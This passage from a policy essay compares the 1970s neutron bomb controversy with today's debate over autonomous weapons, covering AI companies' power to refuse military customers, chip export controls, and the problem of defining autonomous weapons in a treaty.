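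NATO wanted the neutron warhead to replace an older one, so stopping it kept the older warhead in service. Autonomous drones may mostly add to an army's weapons rather than replace them. An army short of pilots could use them for attacks it could not otherwise make, and a ban would then prevent those attacks instead of shifting them to a cruder weapon.

NATO's targeting plans from around 1980, if governments ever release them, would show whether commanders meant to fire neutron warheads instead of the older ones or, as one Senate adviser claimed, alongside them. The equivalent evidence for drones would be the attack records of units that have received autonomous ones. If the units' total number of attacks stayed about the same, the new drones were replacing other weapons, but if it rose sharply, a ban would save more lives than the neutron bomb's opponents could have hoped to save.

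### Laboratories and companies

Livermore and Los Alamos designed warheads for one customer, the American government, which owned the work. When Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, the laboratories could not offer it to anyone else. AI companies own their models and sell them to many customers.

This gives companies a power that the laboratories lacked. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026, although the Pentagon could turn to its competitors. Gibbons is uneasy about how few people hold this power. The heads of the leading AI companies decide more or less alone whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. She compares them to an American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.

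It also makes the technology harder for governments to hold back. Lamberth and Scharre found that free equivalents of the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. They think controls on advanced chips are a promising way to limit access, because companies need thousands of chips to train a leading model. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and a drone does not need a leading model to recognise a truck. Chip controls could slow the most advanced military AI but do little to limit cheap autonomous weapons.

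Private ownership probably matters less for weapons than for AI in general. Armies are still the main buyers, and a president can decline to order an autonomous drone much as Carter declined to order neutron warheads. The difference is that other countries can buy or build similar drones whatever the president decides.

The crucial question is whether a supplier's refusal has ever left an army without a weapon it wanted. The Pentagon's records of replacing Claude should help answer it by showing how long the replacement took, whether the new models did the work as well, and whether any project stopped. If one did stop for lack of a willing supplier, companies would have halted a military project by refusing to supply it, which scientists at Livermore never attempted.

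### A warhead and a software setting

The neutron bomb was easy to single out. Newspapers could name it, Congress could vote on its funding, and Carter could postpone production of specific parts. An autonomous weapon can be harder to single out, since it may be an ordinary drone with one setting changed.

In The Cipher Brief, Scharre compared the spread of automation in weapons to its spread in cars, which gained intelligent cruise control, automatic lane keeping and self-parking one feature at a time. Campaigning against a change is difficult when it has no obvious starting point. Definitions of autonomous weapons can also cover weapons that few people want to ban. Quillette's writer pointed out that Patriot air-defence missiles in automatic mode already meet the Pentagon's definition, and that the countries that own them unsurprisingly opposed a ban.

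The neutron bomb was less distinct from other weapons than it seemed, since other very small nuclear weapons also killed mainly by radiation. The *Washington Post*'s phrase "neutron killer warhead" made a difference of degree look like a new kind of weapon. Opponents of autonomous weapons have tried to do the same with the phrase "killer robots" and a Future of Life Institute video about small drones that massacre students. Quillette's writer dismissed the video as propaganda, and it may be, but the slogan that the neutron bomb spared property was also inaccurate and still succeeded in building opposition to the bomb.

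Treaties can also make a messy category look simple. Countries that join the ban on cluster munitions promise "never under any circumstances" to use them. The exceptions are in the definition, which Australia made sure would not cover an artillery shell it wanted to keep. Scharre and Lamberth think this appearance of simplicity makes the ban stronger. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also make a plain promise and put the difficult distinctions in its definitions, if diplomats could agree on those distinctions.

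Researchers could run a survey experiment to test how much the lack of a distinct object matters. They could describe the same attack to two groups, telling one that a purpose-built autonomous weapon carried it out and the other that an existing drone did so after a software update. If the first group objected much more strongly, campaigners against autonomous weapons would have a harder task than the neutron bomb's opponents did.
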